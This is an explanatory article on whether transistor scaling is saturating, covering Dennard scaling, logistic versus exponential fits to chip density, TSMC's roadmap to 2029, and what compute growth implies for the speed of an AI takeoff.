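# Is transistor scaling saturating, and what does compute growth imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

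## Moore's law, computing power and AI takeoff: the background

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. For decades afterwards, chips improved as transistors shrank. Whether transistors can keep shrinking now matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) as well as to engineers, because developers train and run AI systems on very large numbers of chips, and more computing power has generally produced more capable systems. Some researchers expect that once AI is about as able as people at most intellectual work, it will quickly become far more capable. They call this transition takeoff, and its speed depends in part on how fast computing power can grow.

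A transistor is an electrical switch. Current can flow between two contacts, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A third contact, the gate, sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that switches the flow of electrons on or off (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026). On and off stand for 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together compute a simple logical function such as AND, and billions of them make a processor. The chip runs at the supply voltage, and a transistor turns on at the threshold voltage.

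A smaller transistor takes up less silicon, so more of them fit on a chip of the same size. It also moves less electric charge each time it switches, so it switches faster and uses less energy. For a long time the industry got all of these gains together, and people got used to talking about hardware progress as if it were one thing.

### What Moore observed

Moore's original argument was about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but each added component also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole circuit. At any given time, then, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.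 The number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and ten more years of that growth would bring it to 65,000. The evidence for this trend was thin, since Moore had drawn a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The trend held up rather well. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 amounted to a 65,000-fold increase, or sixteen doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", as engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Shrinking in the narrow sense therefore accounted for five of the sixteen doublings, less than a third, even in the years that gave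 Moore's law its name.

Moore thought cleverness could yield at most another factor of four, because the best designs already packed components almost as tightly as possible. He saw no such limit near for chip size or line width. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about the end of the 1970s. His revision is a useful model for later arguments about saturation, since he identified the input that was nearly exhausted and worked out how much growth the others could still supply.

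Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law now gives the two-year version and adds that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost". In ordinary use the phrase covers at least five quantities:

- Transistors per chip. This number can rise because the transistors are smaller, but also because the chip is bigger.
- Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. This is the measure closest to what people mean by shrinking.
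- Cost per transistor. If a square millimetre of the newer chip costs twice as much to make, a doubling of density saves nothing.
- Speed, usually the clock frequency, which is the number of steps a processor takes each second.
- Computing per dollar, or price-performance: the computing operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. It depends on all of the above, and on chip design and the seller's profit margin as well.

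Until the early 2000s these mostly improved together, so confusing them did little harm. They improved together because of Dennard scaling, a relationship between transistor size and power use described in 1974, and stopped doing so when that relationship broke down.

### Dennard scaling

Packing more switches into the same area ought to make a chip hotter. Moore had already remarked in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area. At IBM, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, turned this into a design rule. Divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and divide the voltages by k too. (The concentration of impurities in the silicon has to go up by k, to keep the smaller device under the gate's control.) The consequences follow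 one from another:

1. Area is length times width, so it falls by k².
2. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same and electrons travel at the same speed. They have a shorter way to go, and the transistor switches k times faster.
3. Capacitance, the charge a gate holds per volt, varies with area divided by insulator thickness. It falls by k²/k, which is k.
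4. The energy of one switching event varies with capacitance times voltage squared. It falls by k × k², which is k³.
5. Power is energy per event times events per second. With k³ less energy and k times as many events, it falls by k².
6. Power and area have both fallen by k², so the heat from each square millimetre does not change.

In practice k was about 1.4 for each new generation of chips, and 1.4 squared is about 2, so each generation fit twice as many transistors into the same area and made each about 40 per cent faster, without increasing the heat to be removed. Dennard's team tested the rule by building transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick, a fivefold reduction. After they rescaled current and voltage by five, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided, though they attributed the exactness of the current match partly to luck.

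### Why the rule failed

The 1974 paper identified one property that does not scale, the current that flows when a transistor is supposed to be off. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why. An off transistor is an energy barrier to electrons. At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons have a spread of energies, and a few always get over the barrier. How many do depends on the barrier's height, which is the threshold voltage, compared with a thermal voltage of about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Shrinking the transistor does not change the thermal voltage, so the leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold.

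Leakage did not matter when thresholds were near 800 millivolts, but cutting the threshold from 800 to 300 multiplies it by 100,000. At about the 90-nanometre process node, in the early 2000s, leakage began to take a noticeable share of a chip's power. (A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing; the number in its name no longer measures any physical dimension.) From then on the threshold voltage could hardly fall, which also limited cuts to the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay version of a 2024 conference paper, supply voltage had fallen from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. It then stayed roughly at that level.

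Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, reworked the scaling rules for constant voltage, assuming that speed still rises by a factor of k. The table compares their result, for wires and transistors that shrink at the same rate, with Dennard's 1974 rule.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k (1974) | Voltage stays constant (2006) |
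|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | falls by k² | falls by k² |
| Switching speed | rises by k | rises by k |
| Energy per switching event | falls by k³ | falls by k |
| Power per transistor | falls by k² | no change |
| Heat per unit area | no change | rises by k² |

The last row is the trouble. Heat per unit area now doubles with each generation.

Clock speeds stopped rising because voltage stopped falling and because designers had already used nearly all the power that cooling allowed. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues showed in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that designers had been raising clock frequency about twofold per generation, although faster transistors provided only a factor of 1.4. They got the rest by having the processor do less work in each clock cycle. Along with other changes to speed up the chips, this had raised power density about thirtyfold since the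 mid-1980s. By the end of the period, processors used close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council took to be the physical limit for air cooling.

Clock frequencies rose from 740 kilohertz in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to about 3 gigahertz in the 2000s, but had reached only 5 to 6 gigahertz by 2022. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, judged that the transistors of that year could have run at tens of gigahertz if it had been possible to keep them cool.

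Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Etiemble estimates that a core's power use grows roughly in proportion to its area, but its performance grows only with the square root of the area. Four small cores can therefore do about twice the work of one large core of the same total area, for the same power, if the work can be split into parts that run at the same time. The arithmetic of neural networks splits easily, unlike much ordinary software. This is one reason AI has benefited more than word processing from the last twenty years of chips.

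Two Intel processors show how much faster transistor counts grew than clock speeds. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports that a Pentium 4 from 2004 had about 125 million transistors and a Core i7 from 2014 had about 1.4 billion, eleven times as many. The newer chip's clock was only marginally faster. By 2014, people had good reason to call Moore's law finished only if they took it to be about speed rather than transistor counts.

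### Three shapes of growth

Whether something is levelling off is a question about the shape of its growth, and three shapes come up again and again.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time, as in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Both of Moore's forecasts predicted exponential growth.

Logistic growth starts out almost exponentially and then slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, a series might run 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. The first few terms are nearly the same as in an exponential series. This makes it hard to tell from early data whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it is, which is a problem for anyone fitting a logistic curve to transistor density.

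In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its first four doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, so that it reaches 16 after 15 years. If the pattern continued, the quantity would become infinite after 16 years. No physical quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic curve can describe growth only until some limit takes over. Hyperbolic growth matters here because it can arise when a technology speeds up its own improvement.

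### Effective compute and takeoff

What a developer gets out of a given budget depends on training methods as well as hardware, because better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. If a new method needs a quarter of the operations and the developer also doubles the hardware, effective compute rises eightfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that put the gain in software efficiency at roughly three- to fourfold a year.

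From here on, "takeoff" means the transition from AI that is about as capable as people at most intellectual work to AI that is far more capable. Takeoff speed is how long this transition takes, which is separate from when it begins. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of a French AI safety centre's textbook, makes the same distinction between takeoff speed and timelines, and describes a slow takeoff as lasting months or years and a fast one as lasting days or even hours. The textbook cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who likens even a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the pace.

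CeSIA also associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with hyperbolic growth. This is a reasonable first guide, but the shape of a growth curve doesn't determine its speed. Exponential growth with a doubling time of one month will stay ahead for years of hyperbolic growth whose first doubling takes eight years. Hyperbolic growth may also reach a limit after two or three doublings, when the total increase is still small.

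Knowing whether transistor scaling is saturating would not settle how fast an AI takeoff would be. Effective compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Transistor density is one of many factors, including design, that affect chip performance, and it has no direct effect on the number of chips or the efficiency of the software. If chips stopped improving, but each year developers doubled the number they ran and halved the operations their software needed, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year. That growth might be hard to sustain, because chips cost money, require factories and use electricity.

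The parts are not fully independent, because some of the gains that forecasters attribute to software would not have appeared without larger machines. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separated improvements in language models that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of computing power, and tested both on small models. Together, the improvements that help at any scale were equivalent to up to 3.5 times as much computing power. The others made the smallest models worse and only caught up with the baseline as the models grew. The paper concludes that limits on hardware would slow AI without stopping it, which seems right, though experiments on small models cannot show by how much.

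Even steady progress in chips would not guarantee a fast takeoff, since each further gain in ability might require far more computing than the last. The effect of an end to transistor scaling also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If transistor density doubles every two years, it rises by a factor of 1.4 in one year and 32 in ten. A one-year takeoff would run largely on chips that already existed or were about to leave the factory, so an end to scaling would affect it mainly through the stock of chips at the start. A ten-year takeoff would last long enough for the lost density gains to affect it as well.

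## Fitting exponential and logistic curves to transistor density

A logistic curve looks exponential at first, so transistor density could double steadily for a long time and still be close to a ceiling. Several researchers have tried to estimate that ceiling by fitting curves to the density of past chips. One detailed attempt estimated a maximum that an AI chip has since exceeded about tenfold. The reasons it was wrong matter here because people forecast AI progress in the same way.

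### Why early data hide the ceiling

In logistic growth, the slowdown depends on how close the quantity already is to its ceiling. Let N be transistor density, K the ceiling, and r the growth rate when N is still tiny. Then the increase per year is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

and dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, r(1 − N/K). The curve that satisfies this equation is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

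where τ is the midpoint, the date at which N reaches half of K. Before the midpoint, each year adds more transistors per square millimetre than the year before. After it, each year adds fewer.

The table follows a logistic curve whose density doubles every two years at the outset.

| Density as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate as a share of its starting value | Doubling time at that rate | Years since density was at 1% |
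|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 years | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years | 7 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.7 years | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 13 |
| 90% | 10% | 20 years | 20 |

At 1 per cent of the ceiling, density would double every 24.2 months instead of every 24. Real chips vary too much for anyone to notice the difference, yet the growth rate would fall to half its original value only about 13 years later.

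If two forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about the ceiling on transistor density, their predicted dates for the slowdown differ by less than seven years, because density that doubles every two years grows tenfold in that time. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the final density and still be roughly right about the decade in which growth slows.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for S-shaped curves in general. Early observations reveal a lot about the growth rate r and almost nothing about the ceiling K, and this reverses past the midpoint. Three perfectly accurate measurements would determine a logistic curve, but only if the process is logistic, which nobody knows in advance. Sandberg's team constructed an S-curve that is exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and slows only then. Even unlimited, error-free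 data from the first half would leave the ceiling unknown.

S-curves fitted to early data tend to err by placing the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint is reached as a lower bound. They cite the repeated forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, which failed as production kept rising.

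### Burg and Ausubel's waves

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. The early chips came from Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore worked before he co-founded Intel, and the later ones came from Intel. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014.

They used density rather than the more usual count of transistors per chip because chips had also been getting bigger. In their data, the count doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Removing the growth in area lengthens the later doubling time from 25 months to 33, which matches their direct fit to density.

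They then compared three kinds of curve.

| Curve | Result of the fit | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase exponential | Density doubles every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two-wave logistic | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six-wave logistic | Midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

In the logistic versions, each wave is an S-curve with its own ceiling, and the density in any year is the sum of the waves. In the two-wave curve, each wave takes 9.5 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. The first levels off at about 2,800 to 3,200 transistors per square millimetre and the second at about 9 to 11 million.

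These ceilings come from the confidence intervals, because some of the point estimates in the published tables fall outside their intervals. The clearest case is the last of the six waves, where the paper gives a ceiling of 10^9.95 transistors per square millimetre, with an interval of 10^6.9 to 10^7.0. That estimate, nearly 9 billion, is presumably a misprint for 10^6.95, or about 9 million.

AICc stands for the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing curves of different complexity. A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, will nearly always pass closer to the data, even if the extra parameters describe nothing except noise. The basic criterion, AIC, therefore combines a measure of the errors with a penalty:

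AIC = n ln(mean squared error) + 2p

where n is the number of data points and p the number of parameters. The corrected version adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), which becomes large when the parameters are many and the data few. Lower scores are better, and only the differences between them mean anything. A gap of d points corresponds to a ratio of e^(d/2) in the support that the data give to the two curves. Taken at face value, the two-wave logistic beats the exponential by about 1,100 to 1, and the six-wave curve beats the two-wave one by about 20 to 1.

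Each logistic wave has three parameters (a ceiling, a growth rate and a midpoint), so two waves have six and six waves have eighteen. One chip a year from 1959 to 2013 gives at most 55 data points. With that many, the penalty for parameters is about 14 points for two waves and 55 for six. The six-wave curve has to fit the data closely enough to offset the difference, and by Burg and Ausubel's figures it did.

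### What the scores leave out

The case against a simple exponential looks sound as far as it goes. The exponential's errors were not random, since it underestimated the density of every chip after 1999. But this means density grew faster than the exponential implied, so this part of the case is not evidence of saturation.

The six waves are harder to accept. Burg and Ausubel wrote an algorithm to search the record for spurts of growth followed by several nearly flat years, and used the results as starting values for the fit. AICc penalises the eighteen parameters but doesn't account for the search that determined the number of waves and roughly where they lay. Burg and Ausubel say that estimating midpoints and durations directly from the data minimises overfitting, but it seems more likely to make it worse. A better test would have been to fit the curve to the years before, say, 1995 and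 see how well it predicted the later data.

The waves may also just reflect the timing of new manufacturing processes, since a company that introduces one every few years will show jumps and pauses in density for that reason alone. Burg and Ausubel partly acknowledge this when they say that pauses make economic sense, because a company needs time to earn back what it spent on the last advance.

They try to tie the waves to particular inventions, such as the first commercial planar transistor in 1959 and lithography with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s, but the matching is loose. For example, they assign Intel's 80486 processor, released in 1989, to the wave centred on 1999, although they also list one centred on 1991. There were so many inventions over those sixty years that at least one would probably fit each wave by chance.

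### Chips after 2013

The best test of the fit is whether it predicts later chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. That is 98 million per square millimetre, roughly ten times the ceiling of the two-wave curve.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the H100 is a different kind of chip from a different manufacturer, TSMC, and average density depends on what a chip contains as well as on how small its transistors are. But Intel's own chips, which are a fairer test, also passed the ceiling. An Intel laptop processor from 2015 had 1.9 billion transistors on 133 square millimetres, or 14 million per square millimetre, about a third above the top of the interval. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors of 2023 had roughly 28 to 30 million per square millimetre.

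Burg and Ausubel looked at unofficial estimates for some chips released after 2013 and thought these seemed to validate their model. That is hard to reconcile with a chip that had exceeded the model's ceiling six years before they published.

On the two-wave curve, density had already reached 91 per cent of the ceiling by 2013. That is well past the midpoint, where data do carry information about K, so the early-data problem described above doesn't quite apply. The more likely problem is that the series ended during a pause between two processes, which looked like a limit. Intel's densest chips of 2012 had nearly 9 million transistors per square millimetre, and the company kept using the same 22-nanometre process until its 14-nanometre one was ready. The confidence interval around the ceiling is narrow because the model includes exactly two waves and doesn't allow for a third.

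Density had levelled off in a very similar way before. Intel's 80286 of 1982 and its 80386 of 1985 both had about 2,700 transistors per square millimetre, close to the ceiling of the first of the two waves. A forecaster fitting a logistic curve in 1985 could easily have concluded that density would settle at around 3,000 per square millimetre, but by 2012 it was about 3,000 times that level.

Extrapolating the rejected exponential from Intel's densest chip of 2012, with density doubling every 33 months, gives about 109 million transistors per square millimetre in 2022, very close to the H100. It does much worse for Intel's own chips, giving 140 million for 2023, when Sapphire Rapids had about 30 million. Sapphire Rapids may not have been Intel's densest product that year, so the exponential was too high by a factor of at most about five and the logistic too low by a factor of at least three.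 Intel fell behind TSMC in these years, which no curve fitted to data from before 2014 could have predicted.

### Stacked S-curves

A defender of the logistic curve can reply that a new wave had begun. In 2021, Burg and Ausubel thought the next spurt of growth was due and suggested that demand from AI might pay for it. A typical wave in their six-wave curve raises density about tenfold, so one more wave would have brought density to about the H100's level.

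Their paper credits the management writers Richard Foster and Clayton Christensen with the idea that long-run progress consists of successive S-curves. Each technology improves quickly, meets its limits and slows down, and companies then switch to a successor with room to improve. Some computer scientists call this switch technology jumping and use it to explain why exponential growth in computing has lasted so long. For example, when heat stopped clock speeds from rising, designers switched to chips with several cores.

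Successive S-curves can add up to something very close to an exponential. If a series of technologies levels off at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each arriving seven years after the last, the total rises in steps but doubles about every two years over several decades. Burg and Ausubel's six waves behave similarly. Between the first wave and the sixth, the midpoint moves from 1966 to 2008 and the ceiling rises from about 20 transistors per square millimetre to about 9 million, an average doubling time of 27 months. The six-wave logistic and an exponential therefore describe nearly the same long-run history. They differ in the short-term fluctuations, and their forecasts differ only if new waves stop arriving.

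This reply weakens the logistic curve's prediction of saturation, because if another wave can always begin, the ceiling of the current wave doesn't limit density. The limit then depends on how many waves are left. Burg and Ausubel tried to estimate this by fitting another logistic curve through the midpoints of their six waves, and concluded that growth might saturate after one or possibly two more. At a tenfold increase per wave, that would mean a final density between 100 million and 1 billion transistors per square millimetre. They call the exercise a "speculative leap", which is fair because the ceiling is even harder to infer from a three-parameter curve fitted to only six points, which themselves came from a fit.

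There is also no guarantee that a successor will appear. Air speed records rose through several generations of engine. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the last of these reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record still stands because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for something faster. Scott Alexander uses the example to show that growth can stop for lack of money as well as for physical reasons. Each new generation of chips has had a paying market so far, which is a reason to expect further waves but gives little indication of how many.

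### Jones's footprint plot

One can look for a slowdown without estimating a ceiling. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a Soft Machines post by the physicist Richard Jones, plots the smallest area a transistor could occupy at each process node since 1994. Jones calculates this area by multiplying the metal pitch, the minimum spacing of the wires, by the contacted gate pitch, the spacing from one transistor's gate to the next. This avoids two of the difficulties with Burg and Ausubel's data, because the result does not depend on the mix of circuits in a particular chip or on one company's fortunes.

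The plot shows density doubling every 2.2 years up to 2002. Growth slows slightly over the next three nodes, up to 2009. Around 2012, manufacturers began to stand the channel up as a fin, with the gate wrapped round it, because flat transistors couldn't be shrunk any further. This design, the finFET, kept the trend going for roughly another decade. Jones sees a marked levelling off at TSMC's "2 nanometre" node, which replaces the fin with wires completely surrounded by the gate.

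Jones concludes that Moore's law in the strict sense "has run its course", because growth whose doubling time keeps lengthening is no longer exponential. The slowdown in the plot is good evidence, and better than a fitted ceiling. But the plot measures only two spacings on the surface of the chip, so it misses gains from arranging transistors more cleverly within the same spacings or from stacking them. Moore attributed a large part of early progress to such clever arrangement. Jones notes that the industry's roadmap projects that placing one transistor on top of another will roughly double density, with no further shrinking of dimensions after that. Footprint could therefore level off some years before density does.

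A slowdown also doesn't have to lead to a ceiling. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, proposes a curve in which density keeps growing forever, but by a smaller percentage each year. The logarithm of density rises in proportion to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943, rather than in proportion to t as on an exponential curve. The starting year is when work began on the early computer ENIAC and has no physical meaning in the formula.

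The formula has growth slowing very gradually. If density doubled every 24 months in 1975, it would still double about every 28 months in 2022, whereas Zhang puts the actual doubling time at more than three years. The fit is therefore doubtful, but the shape is still worth taking seriously, because it is very hard to tell from the recent slowdown whether density is approaching a ceiling or will just keep growing more slowly. These two possibilities have quite different implications for the 2040s.

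### The same method applied to AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, cite Burg and Ausubel and apply the stacked logistic curve to AI. Their main data are a cumulative count of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fit three waves, with midpoints, where growth is fastest, in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They expect the current wave, built on deep learning, to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses people and then improves itself at an explosive rate, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

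The most obvious weakness is that the data count famous systems and don't measure how capable they are. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of capability show progress speeding up relative to a steady trend fitted from 2023 onward. The acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models jumped ahead when they appeared and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

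The predicted peak is also suspicious. The data stop in 2023, and the fitted midpoint falls in 2024. The final ceiling, about 1,700 systems, is a little over twice the curve's 2023 level. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves tend to produce almost exactly this pattern when the true midpoint is still unknown. Jin and colleagues support their result with what they call cross-validation, a term that normally means testing a curve on data held back from the fit. They instead fitted another logistic curve to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. Those data also stop in 2023 and also gave a midpoint around 2024, so the second fit is open to the same error.

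The three-wave logistic scores much better than an ordinary exponential, with an AIC of 169 against 444. But the log-periodic power law, which economists and physicists use to describe financial bubbles, comes within half a point of the logistic. In this formula, growth accelerates towards a critical date. The paper's own scores therefore barely separate a wave that is about to fade from growth that is heading for a blow-up, and it is difficult to see how the data could rule out a singularity.

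A more careful version of the argument uses a measure of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the results for the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and estimated that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

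Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential. However, they had chosen its parameters to minimize that error, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of task length. Squared error on the raw scale depends mostly on the last few models, which have the longest task lengths. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is not rigorous, and say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their argument for that narrower point has merit. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the next model released did not follow the S-curve.

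### What could identify a ceiling

Alexander's alternative is to assume that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. This rule gives an absurd answer for transistor density, which has been growing for more than sixty years. Another sixty years at 33 months per doubling would multiply the H100's density by nearly four million. If the transistors were all in a single layer, each would have less than a tenth of the area of a silicon atom.

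Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and would rather model the process that produces the trend. Sandberg and colleagues also recommend this, and they tested a simple version of it. They generated five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then used those points to estimate the ceiling. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. Individual estimates were still far from 1 in both cases.

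For chips, the useful outside knowledge is which dimensions can still shrink, which circuits have already stopped shrinking, and what manufacturers have committed to building. Moore used this kind of engineering knowledge in 1975, when he predicted a slower doubling because designers had nearly run out of wasted space to remove. He had less data than Burg and Ausubel and did not need to fit an S-curve.

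## How much denser chips are still getting: logic, memory and the roadmap to 2029

Chipmakers announce new processes years before production starts, so we can use their plans to estimate how dense the best chips of 2029 will be. TSMC (2025), the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, expects its A14 process to fit over 20 per cent more logic into a square millimetre than N2, which entered production about three years before A14 is due. At that rate, logic density would double in about eleven years. SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip, has hardly shrunk since 2020, and DRAM, the main memory, takes about a decade to double in density.

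### What sets the density of logic

Engineers assemble logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits. The cells in a row all have the same height, so that they fit together like bricks. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, and its height is a number of wiring tracks multiplied by the metal pitch, the spacing of the wires:

cell area = (gate pitches across × gate pitch) × (tracks × metal pitch)

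With a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a metal pitch of 25, a four-transistor cell that is three gate pitches wide and six tracks high would measure 150 by 150 nanometres. That gives a density of 178 million transistors per square millimetre. Reducing the height to five tracks would raise the density to 213 million, a gain of 20 per cent with no change in either pitch. Jones's footprint plot would not show this gain.

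Chipmakers increasingly rely on gains of this sort because pitches have become hard to shrink. The smallest gate pitch anyone has shown for stacked transistors is 42 nanometres, in a Samsung experiment described in *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). That is thirty times the "1.4 nanometres" that the trade press uses as a label for A14.

### From fins to sheets to stacks

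A shorter cell leaves less room for each transistor, which must still carry enough current to switch the next one quickly. A finFET can have only a whole number of fins, such as three, two or one, so taking one away to save height removes a large share of its current.

Nanosheet transistors replace the fins with a stack of flat silicon ribbons, each surrounded by the gate. A stack carries more current than a single ribbon in the same area, and designers can choose the ribbons' width freely. Surrounding the ribbons also gives the gate better control of the current, which reduces leakage. TSMC adopted nanosheets with N2, which entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026).

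The next step is to stack transistors in pairs. Nearly all logic combines an n-type transistor, which conducts when the gate voltage is high, with a p-type, which conducts when it is low. The two now sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. In principle this halves the area, but the wires to the lower transistor take up some of the space saved. Silicon Semiconductor reports that TSMC has built an experimental CFET memory cell about 30 per cent smaller than a comparable nanosheet cell, which would raise density by a factor of about 1.4.

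Samsung has built a 42-nanometre CFET with three sheets in each of its two transistors, and Intel has made working CFET inverters, the simplest logic circuit, at a gate pitch of 45 nanometres. One obstacle is heat. If a manufacturer builds the upper transistor after the lower one, the lower one has to survive the high temperatures used to make the upper one. IBM has shown a p-type transistor that withstands more than 900°C. These are all laboratory results, and production is some way off. The Belgian research institute imec expects CFETs to become viable only at what it calls the 0.7-nanometre node, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026).

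Imec is also working on replacing silicon channels with materials a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulphide. The contacts in its 2026 devices were 50 nanometres apart. Silicon transistors already have contacts at least that close together, so the new materials do not yet increase density.

### Power from the back, and cells designed with the process

All the wires on a conventional chip lie above the transistors, where thick power lines take up space that signal wires could use. Moving the power lines to the underside of the chip frees some of that space and shortens the path of the current, so less voltage is lost. TSMC will introduce this with a process called A16. The company promises 8 to 10 per cent more density than N2P, an improved version of N2, and about as much extra speed at the same power.

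Moving power lines to the back of the chip is a one-time gain. It also costs extra, so A14 does without it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. Many phone chips would gain little from it.

Other gains come from adjusting the cells and the manufacturing process to suit each other, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimisation. Process engineers who know which layouts designers need can tune the process to print those tightly, without having to support others. TSMC's N2U, a late version of N2 planned for 2028, relies on this method and will be only 2 to 3 per cent denser than N2P. A14 uses it on a larger scale, with fast cells for the circuits that limit a chip's speed and efficient ones for the rest.

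### Lithography and the machine TSMC has not adopted

Manufacturers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive film. The narrowest line they can print is

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the film and on various optical tricks. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine produces this light by hitting tiny droplets of tin twice with a laser, and focuses it with mirrors that are smooth almost to the atom.

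Standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33. The newer "high-NA" machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML have an aperture of 0.55, so with the same k they print lines 40 per cent narrower. A chipmaker without a high-NA machine can still make finer patterns by using two exposures, each of which prints every other line. This takes longer, and misalignment between the exposures can ruin the chip.

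TSMC does not plan to use high-NA machines in volume production before 2030 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). Intel intends to use them for its 14A process in 2027 or 2028. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, attributed the decision to the machines' price, which he called "very, very expensive", and said that the company's researchers kept finding ways to do without them (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*).

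TSMC's rate of progress is therefore partly a commercial choice. The company could buy a machine that prints finer lines, but it has decided that the finer lines are not yet worth the money.

### TSMC's roadmap and the rate it implies

TSMC (2026) added three processes to its plans, namely A13, A12 and N2U. The table combines its figures with those collected by Tom's Hardware.

| Process | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
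|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 7–10% higher (whole chip) | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 2–3% higher (logic) | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 23% higher (logic), about 20% (whole chip) | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 6% less area | no figure | no figure | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

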